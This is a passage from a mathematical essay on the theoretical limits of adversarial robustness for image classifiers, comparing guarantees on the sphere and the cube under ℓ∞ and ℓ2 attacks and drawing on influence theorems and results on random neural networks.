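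More noise lowers the density, but not enough. If 1,000 dimensions are missing, ε₁ would have to be about 0.497 to bring the density factor down to 164. Noise that large can turn almost any image into uniform grey on its own, and the argument from the centre of the cube already covers such attacks.

### Answering "don't know"

Shafahi and colleagues also consider a classifier that can output "don't know" instead of a class. It could assign classes only in small regions around real images, so that an attacker might find no nearby image with a wrong class. They point out that the attacker could still make the classifier useless by pushing images into the "don't know" region. In the theorem, images that can be pushed there count as attackable because "don't know" is a label other than c.

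In some applications a rejection does little harm, and then only a wrong class should count as a successful attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed how little this relaxation can gain. Call a classifier with a "don't know" option robust at an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. From any such classifier, Tramèr constructs an ordinary one that is robust at the same image for attacks of up to ε/2:

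1. If the original classifier gives the altered image a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use the class of that one.

The search always succeeds, because the unaltered image is within ε/2 of the altered one and the classifier accepts it. Any accepted image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the unaltered image, so its class is correct. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds for every distance, including ℓ∞.

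The search may be far too slow to run, but a guarantee that adversarial examples exist also covers slow classifiers. Any limit on ordinary classifiers at ε/2 therefore also applies to classifiers with a "don't know" option at ε.

On the half-cube task, the gain is exactly this factor of 2. Without rejection, the cut at x₁ = 1/2 leaves 6.3% of each class attackable at ε = 8/255. If the classifier rejects every image with x₁ within 4/255 of the cut, it wrongly rejects 3.1% of each class, but no attack of size 8/255 can carry any other image across the rejected band. No other rule can bring both classes below 3.1%, because Tramèr's construction would turn it into an ordinary classifier that beats the exact limit at 4/255.

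## Is the sphere more vulnerable, or is it measured in smaller units?

For a class that fills half of the cube, no proof can guarantee much more than 53% against an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255. For the same attack size, the sphere formula gives 86% in 3,072 dimensions. But a change of 8/255 is a much larger step on the sphere, because its coordinates vary less. The attack moves a coordinate of the cube by about a ninth of its standard deviation (1/√12 ≈ 0.289), but it moves a coordinate of the unit sphere by 1.74 standard deviations (0.018 each).

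Shafahi and colleagues compare the two guarantees at equal ε. The comparison below first puts both spaces on the same scale. Its figures are calculated from the formulas above and are not results from their paper.

### The half-sphere that uses one coordinate

A fair comparison needs the minimum growth under ℓ∞ expansion of any set covering half the sphere, which may be larger than the published formula guarantees. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate assigns one class to the half-sphere x₁ ≤ 0. For small ε, the ℓ∞ expansion of this half-sphere is the set x₁ ≤ ε.

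By Lévy's inequality, any set that covers half of the sphere expands to cover at least the share where x₁ ≤ sin ε. For small ε, this is almost the same as the share where x₁ ≤ ε. At ε = 8/255 in 3,072 dimensions, both shares are 95.9%, and they differ by only about 0.003 percentage points. A more careful calculation can thus raise the guarantee for V_c = 1 from 86% to 95.9%. No proof can raise it further, so the sphere's guarantee is as tight as the cube's.

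The result for this half-sphere depends on how ε compares with the standard deviation of a coordinate. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) quotes upper and lower bounds for the share of the sphere where x₁ exceeds a height τ. In high dimensions, both bounds depend almost entirely on τ√n, the height in standard deviations. The sphere formula reaches 99% coverage at about 2.9 standard deviations in every high dimension. At that height, the quoted bounds put the uncovered share between 0.09% and 0.27%, and the true value is 0.2%. The half-sphere's actual coverage reaches 99% at 2.33 standard deviations.

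The thresholds of 0.052 in 3,072 dimensions and 0.0074 in 150,528 dimensions are therefore the same number of standard deviations. The larger image has smaller coordinates because a total length of 1 is spread over more of them, so the attacker's task is no easier relative to the size of a coordinate.

### Both spaces on one scale

Enlarging the sphere to a radius of √(n/12) gives its coordinates the same standard deviation as the cube's. For CIFAR-10 this radius is exactly 16, which is also the typical distance from the cube's centre to a random point in the cube. About 95% of the cube's volume lies between 15.7 and 16.3 from the centre, so a sphere of radius 16 with the same centre passes through the region that contains nearly all of the cube's volume.

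The enlargement doesn't affect the density factor V_c, but it does change the distances. An attack of size ε on the large sphere corresponds to one of size ε/√(n/12) on the unit sphere, and substituting this into Theorem 1 gives a guarantee of about

1 − 0.63 × V_c × exp(−6ε²).

The dimension has dropped out, as it did from the cube's ℓ∞ formula.

At 8/255 this formula is too loose to be useful, because for V_c = 1 it guarantees only 38%, less than the half the set covers before it expands. The half-sphere gives the exact value. On a sphere of radius r, a coordinate is nearly normal with standard deviation r/√n, a fact that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also uses, so the enlarged half-sphere expands to cover Φ(√12·ε) of the sphere.

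The table gives the smallest fraction of each space that a set covering half of it can cover after an ℓ∞ expansion. The cube's entry at ε = 0.5 is a range from the improved bound in the previous section to the fraction that the corner box in two coordinates covers after expansion.

| ε | Sphere of radius √(n/12) | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 54.3% | 53.1% |
| 0.1 | 63.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.25 | 80.7% | 75.0% |
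| 0.5 | 95.8% | 93.3% to 95.7% |
| 1 | 99.97% | 100% |

At 8/255, enlarging the sphere shrinks its lead over the cube from about 43 percentage points to 1.2. If two classes each fill half of the space and the classifier separates them along one coordinate, the attacker can change the classifier's output for 92% of each class on the unit sphere, 8.7% on the enlarged sphere and 6.3% on the cube.

An attack of 8/255 on the unit sphere corresponds to an attack of 0.502 once the sphere is enlarged so that its coordinates are as spread out as the cube's. On the cube, an attack of that size can turn any picture into uniform grey. The sphere's 95.9% is therefore a guarantee against an attack that is large relative to the spread of the coordinates.

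For a guarantee of 99%, the enlarged sphere needs an ε of 0.67. The cube needs at least 0.61, where the two-coordinate box still keeps 1% of the volume safe, and at most 0.70, where the improved bound reaches 99%. Since 0.67 falls within that range, it isn't clear which space is more vulnerable at this level.

### What remains of the sphere's lead

At small ε, half of the enlarged sphere grows about 38% faster than half of the cube because a single coordinate's distribution is denser near the middle on the sphere. A normal density with a standard deviation of 0.289 peaks at 1.38, while the uniform density is 1 everywhere. An attacker can therefore push more points across the middle on the sphere.

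The two formulas also have different exponents, 6ε² on the enlarged sphere and πε² on the cube, and their ratio is the square of 1.38. The version that Shafahi and colleagues submitted to the ICLR 2019 conference has the correct πε² for the cube. The later version misprints it as 2πε², which makes the two exponents look nearly identical.

A slightly larger sphere, with radius √(n/2π), or about 22.1 for CIFAR-10, would have a coordinate density of 1 in the middle. Expanding half of that sphere by ε covers a fraction Φ(√(2π)·ε) of it, which is the full Gaussian bound for the cube, so the cube's theorem is in effect the sphere's theorem at that radius.

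Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, treats both spaces with a single theorem. It measures attacks against what Dohmatob calls the natural noise level σ of the data, a number that describes how strongly a distribution concentrates. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of a class, then attacks somewhat larger than

σ × √(2 ln(1/μ))

succeed against most of that class. A sphere of radius r has a noise level of about r/√n. For the cube, the map from Gaussian space gives 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. For CIFAR-10, the cube's level is about 22 times that of the unit sphere, which is the whole difference between the two guarantees in this theorem.

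In the Gaussian theorem of Prescott and colleagues, too, only the ratio of ε to the standard deviation matters when the coordinates are independent and have equal variance. Multiplying both the data and the attacker's budget by ten changes nothing.

Dohmatob also states a much stronger result for ℓ∞ attacks on flat spaces such as the cube, but it is false. Under this result, a change of order σ/√n in each coordinate would suffice, so the cube would be as exposed as the unit sphere at equal ε. A coordinate half-space is a counterexample. If a class is spread evenly over the cube and the classifier cuts at x₁ = 1/2, the result implies that at most 0.6% of the class is safe at 8/255, but 46.9% is. The proof wrongly assumes that every point within an ℓ2 distance of √n·ε is also within an ℓ∞ distance of ε, when only the converse is true.

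### Why the ℓ2 effect is real

The ℓ2 thresholds on the sphere also shrink like 1/√n, but this reflects more than a change of units. Two random points on the unit sphere are about √2 apart in ℓ2 whatever the dimension, so an attack of order 1/√n becomes small compared with the distances between points as n grows. Under ℓ∞, by contrast, the coordinates shrink at the same rate as the attack.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) discusses this choice of units for ℓ2 and for the Hamming distance, which counts how many coordinates differ. It defines a normal Lévy family as a sequence of spaces in which, after half of the space expands by b, the share still uncovered is at most k₁ × exp(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂. An attack of order 1/√n can then reach most of the space.

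This behaviour typically appears, they note, when the metric is scaled so that the diameter, or the average distance between random pairs, stays roughly constant as the dimension n grows. The unit sphere already meets this condition, and the cube meets it under ℓ2 after scaling to a diameter of 1. If distances instead grow in proportion to n, as the Hamming distance between bit strings does, the same attack has a size of order √n.

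The two spaces behave alike under ℓ2. The 99% threshold in 3,072 dimensions is 3.0% of the typical ℓ2 distance between random points on the sphere and at most 4.1% on the cube. It is 2.1% of the ℓ2 diameter on the sphere and at most 1.7% on the cube. In both spaces, these percentages fall like 1/√n as the dimension n grows.

The scaled cube also shows that an absolute ε means little by itself. In 3,072 dimensions, a cube with an ℓ2 diameter of 1 has sides of length 0.018. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, or about 0.031, is larger than the side length, so it can turn any point into any other. At equal ε, this cube is more vulnerable than the unit sphere.

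Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make a similar adjustment for images. They replace the ℓ2 size ε with the mean square error per pixel, γ = ε²/n, which changes the exponent on the cube from −πε² to −πnγ. At a fixed error per pixel and a fixed density factor, the ℓ2 guarantee gets stronger as the dimension increases. This adjustment isn't available for ℓ∞ because ε is already a change per pixel.

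### Other yardsticks

The size of an attack can also be measured in units other than the standard deviation of a coordinate. One is the ℓ∞ diameter, the greatest ℓ∞ distance between any two points. It is 1 on the cube and 2 on the unit sphere, where it is reached by opposite poles such as (1, 0, …, 0) and (−1, 0, …, 0). Another is the typical ℓ∞ distance between two random points, which in 3,072 dimensions is about 0.985 on the cube and 0.094 on the unit sphere.

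Under each yardstick, an attack of size 8/255 on the cube matches an attack of some size on the unit sphere. The next table gives the share of the sphere that the half-sphere covers after expanding by that size. The corresponding share on the cube is always 53.1%.

| Yardstick, in 3,072 dimensions | Unit sphere | Cube | Share covered on the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ε | 1 | 1 | 95.9% |
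| ℓ∞ diameter | 2 | 1 | 99.97% |
| Typical ℓ∞ distance of random pairs | 0.094 | 0.985 | 56.6% |
| Standard deviation of a coordinate | 0.018 | 0.289 | 54.3% |
| Dohmatob's noise level | 0.018 | 0.399 | 53.1% |

Measured relative to the diameter, the sphere's guarantee is stronger than the cube's by an even wider margin than at equal ε. The 99% threshold is 2.1% of the diameter on the sphere and 61% to 70% on the cube, a factor of about 30 that grows like √n. But the sphere's diameter is the distance between opposite poles, and random points almost never fall near a pole. At a pole, one coordinate is ±1 and the rest are 0. The largest coordinate of a random point in 3,072 dimensions is typically about 0.067.

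The sphere is still modestly more vulnerable when attack size is measured against the typical ℓ∞ distance between two random points. The 99% threshold is about 45% of that distance on the sphere and 62% to 71% on the cube, so in these units an attack on the cube must be 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. This factor grows with the dimension n, roughly like √(log n), because the ℓ∞ distance between two points is their largest coordinate difference. On the sphere, the differences are nearly normal, so the largest keeps rising relative to the typical one as the number of coordinates grows, while on the cube no difference can exceed 1. For a 224×224 colour image, the factor is still only 1.7 to 1.9.

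The standard deviation seems the best unit for this question. At small ε, the sets that limit the two guarantees are each defined by a single coordinate, so the share of the volume an attack can reach depends only on how that coordinate is distributed, not on the largest difference among thousands of others. But this argument is about typical sets of half the volume, and for very dense classes the extremes matter as well.

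### Room for larger attacks

On the sphere of radius 16, a coordinate can be as large as 16, which is about 55 standard deviations. On the cube, no coordinate is more than 1/2 from the centre, or 1.73 standard deviations, so an attacker needs only a few standard deviations to reach any point. At ε = 1/2 the attacker can move every point to the grey centre, which exposes every class except the one containing the centre. At ε = 1 every class is exposed.

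This limits how dense a class can be for a guarantee on the cube to cover it. At ε = 0.5, the corner box in two coordinates leaves 4.3% of the cube safe. A class spread evenly over that safe region has a density factor of about 23 and no attackable points, so no guarantee based only on the class fraction and the density factor can cover classes this dense at attack sizes up to 0.5. The limit on the enlarged sphere is almost the same, about 24 at ε = 0.5.

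The sphere formula keeps improving as ε grows further. On the enlarged sphere, it gives a nontrivial guarantee for density factors up to about 4 × 10^10 at ε = 2 and about 4 × 10^23 at ε = 3. Attacks of these sizes are impossible on the cube, so Theorem 2 gives no such guarantee for density factors above 164.

The extra room also helps a defender. If a class is spread evenly over the part of the enlarged sphere where x₁ is above 2, about seven standard deviations from the equator, its density factor is about 5 × 10^11. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ will classify the whole class correctly under every ℓ∞ attack smaller than 2. On the cube, no class is safe from an attack of size 1. The sphere's formula can be more informative about dense classes partly because dense classes on the sphere can be much harder to attack.

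Attacks of size 2 are also no longer small on this scale. Two random points of the enlarged sphere typically lie about 1.5 apart in ℓ∞, so such an attack can usually turn one into the other. For a class as concentrated as the photographs that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured, with a density factor of at least 10^1067, the sphere formula would require an ε of about 20, compared with a distance of 25 from the pole to the equator.

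### When equal ε is the right comparison

If data have length 1 and the attacker's tolerance per coordinate is fixed, ε should be measured in absolute units. Suppose a system works with unit vectors, and its sensors cannot detect a change below 0.01 in any coordinate. In 500 dimensions, this lets an attacker move each coordinate by 0.22 standard deviations. In 150,528 dimensions, it is 3.9 standard deviations, enough to make nearly every point vulnerable in any class that covers half of the sphere. The vulnerability is real, and it grows with dimension because the tolerance stays the same while the coordinates shrink.

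The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues also have a natural absolute scale, because the two classes are exactly 0.3 apart. The trained network's nearest errors were at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.18, closer than any point of the other class, which is surprising even without rescaling.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, still presents the sphere bound in this absolute form. It adds that the bound alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice, since real data may lie closer to a structured surface than to a uniform sphere.

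Scaling photographs to length 1 also scales down the attacker's pixel budget, so the sphere's guarantee doesn't apply at 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image whose brightness values have a root mean square of 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, so scaling it reduces a budget of 8/255 to about 0.0011. With that budget, half of the unit sphere expands to only 52.5% of the sphere, and half of the cube expands slightly more at 8/255. The guarantee is much stronger on the sphere only if someone sets the attacker's budget after the scaling and doesn't reduce it as the dimension grows.

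## Which classifiers on the cube are still exposed to small ℓ∞ attacks?

The one-pixel classifier limits how strong any ℓ∞ guarantee on the cube can be, but practical image classifiers use far more of the image. A dense classifier, which gives many coordinates comparable weight, can be vulnerable to much smaller ℓ∞ attacks than those the guarantee covers.

### Average brightness instead of one pixel

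Suppose a classifier assigns label c to a CIFAR-10-sized image when the average of the image's 3,072 values is above 1/2. Like the one-pixel classifier, it divides the cube in half with a flat cut through the centre. At a random point of the cube, each value has a standard deviation of 0.289, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.289/√3,072 ≈ 0.0052.

An attacker can lower every value by 8/255, or about 0.0314. Values already below 8/255 can only fall to 0, so the average drops by slightly less, 0.0309, which is still 5.9 standard deviations. If class c is spread evenly over its half of the cube, only about 3 points in a billion are safe, compared with 94% for the one-pixel classifier. Even a change of one brightness level, 1/255, exposes 55% of the class.

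The two classifiers differ much less under ℓ2 attacks. Exposing half of each class takes an ℓ2 attack of size 0.25 against the one-pixel classifier and 0.19 against the averaging classifier.

### The ratio that matters for linear classifiers

Both are linear classifiers, which multiply each coordinate by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Let w be the list of weights. The best ℓ∞ attack of size ε moves each coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which changes the total by ε × ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the coordinates are independent with standard deviation σ, the total has standard deviation σ × ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The attack therefore moves the total by

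(ε/σ) × ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂

standard deviations, apart from the small loss at the edge of the cube.

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √n, when all weights have the same size. Its square acts as an effective number of coordinates. The table gives the exposure of classifiers that average k values and compare the result with 1/2, for classes spread evenly over the two halves of the cube.

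| Values averaged, k | ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | Share of each class attackable at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 99.9% |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | all but 3 in a billion |

To keep half of each class safe, such a classifier can use at most about 40 effective coordinates. If all 3,072 weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the ratio is about 44, and about two points in a million stay safe.

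The same ratio appears in the surface formula for the ℓ∞ boundary because a flat cut has the same normal vector, w/‖w‖₂, at every point. The cut at average brightness 1/2 has an ordinary area of about 1.38 inside the cube, so its ℓ∞ boundary is 1.38 × 55.4 ≈ 77, compared with 1 for the one-pixel cut.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a linear explanation of adversarial examples in 2014. If n weights have an average size of m, changing every input by ε can shift the weighted sum by εmn, which grows with n. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses this effect by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of the network's gradient. But the shift exposes many points only if it is large compared with the spread of the weighted sums. For independent pixels and comparable weights, the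 spread grows like √n, so the attacker keeps an advantage of √n. For correlated pixels, the advantage can disappear.

### Influences

The theory of influences extends this reasoning to classifiers of any shape. It began with yes-or-no rules on strings of bits. The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it in a random string changes the answer. If a rule copies one bit, that bit has influence 1 and the others have influence 0. In a majority vote among 3,071 bits, each bit has an influence of about 0.014, and the influences add up to about 44.

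Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that a rule can't spread influence arbitrarily thinly. If the answer is yes with probability t, some bit has an influence of at least

c × t(1 − t) × (log n)/n,

where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the rule or on n. A simple averaging argument gives only 1/n times a constant, so the theorem gains a factor of log n. In a rule that treats all bits alike, the influences are equal, so their sum is at least c × t(1 − t) × log n.

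Bits are a poor model for ℓ∞ attacks because an attack smaller than 1 can't flip a bit, while one of size 1 can turn any string into any other.

*Geometric Influences* (Keller, Mossel and Sen, 2012) defines influence for continuous coordinates. The geometric influence of coordinate i on a set A is the rate at which the part of a line inside A grows when it expands along the line, averaged over all lines parallel to axis i. A set is monotone if raising coordinates never takes a point out of it, or if lowering them never does. The paper proves that the geometric influences of a monotone set add up to its ℓ∞ boundary, by expanding the set along one axis at a time and adding the gains. The proof also works for convex sets, but the equality fails for some other sets. For example, the set of points whose coordinates are all rational has an influence sum of 0 and an infinite ℓ∞ boundary.

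Their main results concern Gaussian space, where some coordinate always has a geometric influence of at least a constant times t(1 − t) × √(log n)/n. A set is transitive if, for any two coordinates, some rearrangement of the coordinates takes one to the other and leaves the set unchanged. Every transitive set, monotone or not, has an ℓ∞ boundary of at least a constant times t(1 − t) × √(log n).

The average-brightness classifier has a boundary of order √n, much larger than this lower bound, but some transitive sets come close to the bound. One is the box of points whose coordinates all lie below the same threshold. In 3,072 dimensions, a threshold of 3.51 gives the box half of the Gaussian volume and an ℓ∞ boundary of about 1.3. For the same volume, a half-space that depends on one coordinate has a boundary of 0.40, and one that depends on the sum of all coordinates has a boundary of 22.

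Rotating a set in Gaussian space preserves its volume and ℓ2 distances but changes ℓ∞ distances. Keller and colleagues also proved that a random rotation gives any convex set with a sufficiently regular surface an average ℓ∞ boundary of order √n. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks therefore depends on how a decision boundary lines up with the pixel axes, and a convex region oriented without regard to those axes is typically very exposed.

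### Symmetric classifiers on the uniform cube

The proof that influences add up to the ℓ∞ boundary assumes a density that falls to 0 far from the centre, so it doesn't cover the uniform cube. On the cube, the surface formula gives the same identity for sets with a reasonably smooth surface. The integral of |nᵢ| over the surface is the average number of times a line parallel to axis i crosses the surface, and adding these averages over all axes gives the ℓ∞ boundary.

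A theorem by Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Katznelson and Linial then gives the lower bound. *On The Influences of Variables on Boolean Functions in Product Spaces* (Keller, 2009) restates the theorem, defining the influence of coordinate i as the probability that a random line parallel to axis i contains points both inside and outside the set. By the theorem, every set of volume t, monotone or not, has a coordinate with influence at least a constant times t(1 − t) × (log n)/n. A line that contains both kinds of point crosses the surface at least once, so a transitive set in the cube has an ℓ∞ boundary of at least a constant times t(1 − t) × log n. *Influence in product spaces* (2012) extends the influence theorem to all product spaces.

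The power of log n depends on the distribution of the coordinates. For densities proportional to exp(−|x|^ρ) with ρ > 1, Keller, Mossel and Sen proved a bound of order (log n)^(1 − 1/ρ) for transitive sets. The normal distribution has ρ = 2, which gives √(log n). As ρ grows, the density approaches the uniform density and the exponent approaches 1, consistent with the bound on the cube.

Growth of order log n is slow, and some symmetric classifiers achieve it. One is Ben-Or and Linial's "tribes" rule, which carries over to images. Suppose we divide 3,069 of the 3,072 values into 341 groups of nine and assign label c if at least one group has all nine values below 1/2. Label c then covers 48.7% of the cube. Every value in a group has the same influence, about 0.002, and the ℓ∞ boundary is about 6.2.

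The next table compares this rule with three others in 3,072 dimensions. The exposure figures are calculated assuming each class is spread evenly over the region the classifier assigns to it.

| Rule for label c | Values used | ℓ∞ boundary | Share attackable at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value is below 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 6.3% |
| Some group of nine is entirely below 1/2 | 3,069 | 6.2 | 36% of class c, 39% of the other |
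| The average is above 1/2 | 3,072 | 77 | all but 3 in a billion |
| Every value is below 0.99977 | 3,072 | 1,536 | practically all |

A classifier can therefore use nearly every pixel equally and still keep more than 60% of each class safe at the usual budget. The last row is the cube's version of the Gaussian box. The Gaussian box is among the most robust transitive sets in Gaussian space, but its counterpart is extremely fragile on the cube, where the density doesn't decrease near the faces.

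For transitive sets the boundary bound also covers attacks of finite size. An ℓ∞ expansion treats all coordinates alike, so the expanded set is still transitive and the bound applies again at every stage. Let V be the volume after an expansion by ε. Its growth rate is at least a constant c′ times V(1 − V) × log n. Starting from half of the cube, the uncovered share is therefore at most

1/(1 + n^(c′ε)).

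An attack whose size is a large multiple of 1/log n exposes most of any transitive class that fills half of the cube. Keller and his co-authors proved the corresponding result for monotone transitive sets in Gaussian space, with 1/√(log n) in place of 1/log n.

The bound shrinks so slowly that it may matter little for images of realistic size. With 150,528 values in groups of 14, the group rule has an ℓ∞ boundary of 9.5. An attack of 8/255 then exposes 52% of class c and 59% of the other class. Exposing 99% of class c would take images with about 4 × 10^24 values.

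Transitivity is a strong assumption, but a related symmetry is natural for pictures. Suppose that shifting a picture horizontally or vertically, with the part that leaves one edge re-entering at the opposite edge, never changes a classifier's label. These shifts can move any pixel to any other pixel's position, but they keep the red, green and blue values separate. A third of all coordinates therefore have the same influence as the most influential one, so the log n bound still holds with a constant a third as large.

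### Must a robust classifier depend on few coordinates?

Friedgut proved a kind of converse for bit strings in 1998. A rule whose influences have a small sum agrees, on all but a fraction η of strings, with a rule that uses at most exp(C × sum/η) bits, where C is a constant. If this carried over to the cube with the ℓ∞ boundary in place of the sum, a classifier robust to small ℓ∞ attacks would have to depend mainly on a few coordinates.

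In Gaussian space, Keller, Mossel and Sen proved a version for monotone sets. Its assumption is stronger than a small ℓ∞ boundary because it multiplies each influence I by √(−log I), which gives small influences extra weight.

On the uniform cube the answer depends on the definition of influence. Hatami, in *Decision trees and influences of variables over product probability spaces*, credits Dinur and Friedgut with a proof for increasing functions, under the definition that asks only whether a line contains both kinds of point. They conjectured that the restriction was unnecessary, and Hatami disproved this with a family of decision trees. A small member of the family works as follows on images with 256 brightness levels:

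1. Read the level of one chosen colour value.
2. Use that level to select one of 256 other colour values.
3. Assign label c if the selected value is in the upper half of its range.

Each label depends on only two values, and the influences add up to at most 2. But every rule that uses no more than 128 values disagrees with this classifier on at least a quarter of all images. Hatami proved the weaker result that a decision tree of limited depth approximates any function with a small influence sum, even if the whole tree uses many values.

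Hatami's tree is not a robust classifier, though. An attacker who changes the first value by up to eight levels can usually choose among 17 selected values, and at least one of them almost always gives the other label. Fewer than one in 10,000 images with random levels is safe at 8/255. A line parallel to the first axis crosses the decision boundary about 127 times on average, but these crossings count as one under the definition of influence used in the conjecture.

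Benjamini, Ellis and colleagues (2013), in *Juntas in the ℓ¹-grid and Lipschitz maps between discrete tori*, count every crossing, and with this change the theorem holds for all sets. They work on a grid with k points along each axis, and their proof reduces the problem to Friedgut's theorem:

1. Take k to be a power of 2 and write each coordinate in binary. The set becomes a rule on bits.
2. Flipping one bit moves a coordinate by 1, 2, 4 or some higher power of 2. If the label changes, at least one crossing lies between the start and the end of the jump.
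3. At most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + k/2 = k − 1 such jumps pass over any given crossing. The influences of the bits therefore add up to at most twice the average number of crossings.
4. By Friedgut's theorem, few bits matter, and so few coordinates do.

A separate argument covers other values of k. Because the bound doesn't depend on k, it extends to the continuous cube by taking finer and finer grids. A set with ℓ∞ boundary b agrees, on all but a fraction η of the cube, with a set that depends on at most exp(27.5 × b/η) coordinates.

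Benjamini and colleagues show that the exponential in the bound is necessary, although the constant may not be the best possible. Their example is a coordinate half-space with a small part removed by a tribes rule. This set is close to the half-space, but approximating it more closely takes an enormous number of coordinates. A classifier with a small ℓ∞ boundary can therefore depend on very many pixels for a small share of its decisions.

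With the constant 27.5, the theorem gives no information about real images with 3,072 or 150,528 values. For a set that fills half of the cube, b is at least 1. Only η below 1/2 matters, because a rule that always gives the same answer already achieves 1/2. The theorem therefore allows any number of coordinates up to at least exp(55), or about 8 × 10^23.

The results so far use the boundary, so they describe the start of an expansion. *On the failure of concentration for the ℓ∞-ball* (Austin, 2013) covers attacks of a fixed size. It shows that any two sets in the cube at least an ℓ∞ distance δ apart lie, up to a small share of the volume, inside two sets that are almost as far apart and depend on only q coordinates. The number q depends on δ and the allowed error, but not on the dimension.

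The safe sets of two classes are more than 2ε apart. If a safe point of one class were within 2ε of a safe point of another, the image halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need two labels. Austin's theorem therefore applies to safe sets. It implies that any two-class classifier, monotone or not, agrees with some q-coordinate rule on all its safe points except for a set that takes up a small share of the cube.

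Austin only sketches the proof of this version and expects it to give a very poor estimate of q. The theorem also needs coordinates that vary continuously. It fails for pixels that are either 0 or 1, because no attack smaller than 1 can change them, so every classifier is robust to such attacks.

When coordinates are independent and uniform, strong ℓ∞ robustness pushes a classifier towards using few of them as the dimension grows. But at the size of real images, a classifier can still use nearly all of them and be moderately robust, as the group rule shows.

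### Correlated pixels and separated classes

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and correlation can remove the attacker's advantage over dense classifiers. Suppose each value has a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.289 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The average of 3,072 values then has a standard deviation of 0.204, about 39 times what it would be if the values were independent. An attack of 8/255 moves the average by 0.15 standard deviations and exposes 12% of each class, compared with 8.7% for a classifier that uses one value.

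The same correlation makes other dense classifiers more exposed. One example is a classifier that compares the average of one half of the values with the average of the other half. The brightness that all pixels share cancels out, so the difference between the averages varies very little from image to image. An attacker who raises one half and lowers the other by 8/255 moves this difference by 8.5 standard deviations. For correlated data, a classifier's exposure depends less on how many coordinates it uses than on how much its score varies across images compared with how much an attacker can change it.

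Keller, Mossel and Sen say the most challenging direction is extending their results to dependent coordinates, because it isn't clear how to define influence there. They mention a version of the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem by Graham and Grimmett for some distributions with positively related coordinates, but the influences it uses may have no useful geometric meaning.

Friedgut's theorem can also fail when bits are heavily biased, even if they are independent. Let each bit be 1 with a small probability p, and consider the rule "at least one of these 1/p bits is 1". *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (2026) gives this rule as a counterexample. Its total influence, suitably defined for biased bits, stays bounded as p shrinks, but no rule that uses a bounded number of bits approximates it well. Pixels in almost entirely black images are biased in this way.

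A dense classifier can also be safe if the data stay away from its boundary. If every image in one class has an average brightness above 0.6 and every image in the other has an average below 0.4, no attack of size 8/255 can change the label that the average-brightness classifier gives them. Both classes then have density factors above 10^82, because random points of the cube almost never have such averages.

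### Networks with random weights

Several theorems show that neural networks with random weights have adversarial examples close to a given input. Unlike Theorem 2, these theorems don't have to cover one-pixel classifiers, because random weights almost never produce them.

Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that small ℓ2 changes can flip the sign of the output of most networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For an input x with d coordinates, the change needed is of order ‖x‖₂/√d, up to logarithmic factors, and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, finds it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one ordinary step of about the same length is enough when the network has two layers. Bartlett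 and colleagues extended this to deeper networks whose layers don't differ too much in width. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the restriction on width. They point out that isoperimetry can explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why simple attacks find them so easily.

These theorems measure changes in ℓ2, and they directly imply only a weak result for ℓ∞. For a CIFAR-10 image whose values have a root mean square, ‖x‖₂/√d, of 0.5, they guarantee only that an ℓ∞ attack of order 0.5 exists, and a change that large could turn any picture grey.

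The gradient of a random fully connected network gives a better estimate. Random weights favour no pixel, so the gradient should be dense, with a ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2 length of about 0.8√d ≈ 44, as for the random linear classifier above. By this estimate, an attacker can match the effect of an ℓ2 step of 0.5 by changing every value by ε = 0.5/44 ≈ 0.011, or about 3/255. This is only an order of magnitude, because the theorems don't specify constants or logarithmic factors.

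*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, by Daniely, extends the ℓ2 results to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of the input. Each position holds a vector of d channels. The proof applies the same rotation to all these vectors, which doesn't change the distribution of the random network, and then uses an isoperimetric inequality for the space of rotations. If every layer's activation function is odd, such as the hyperbolic tangent, only the first layer has to be random and convolutional.

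The bound improves with the number of channels d rather than the number of pixels, and a colour photograph has only three channels at each position. The version for odd activations requires an even d, and at d = 4 it gives a positive probability only for changes at least 1.7 times as long as the input. A fully connected first layer counts as a single position with 3,072 channels. The theorem then guarantees, with 90% probability, a sign change within an ℓ2 distance of 18% of the input's length. For the CIFAR-10 image above, that distance is 4.9, which gives no useful limit on ℓ∞ attacks. The proof doesn't show how to find the adversarial example.

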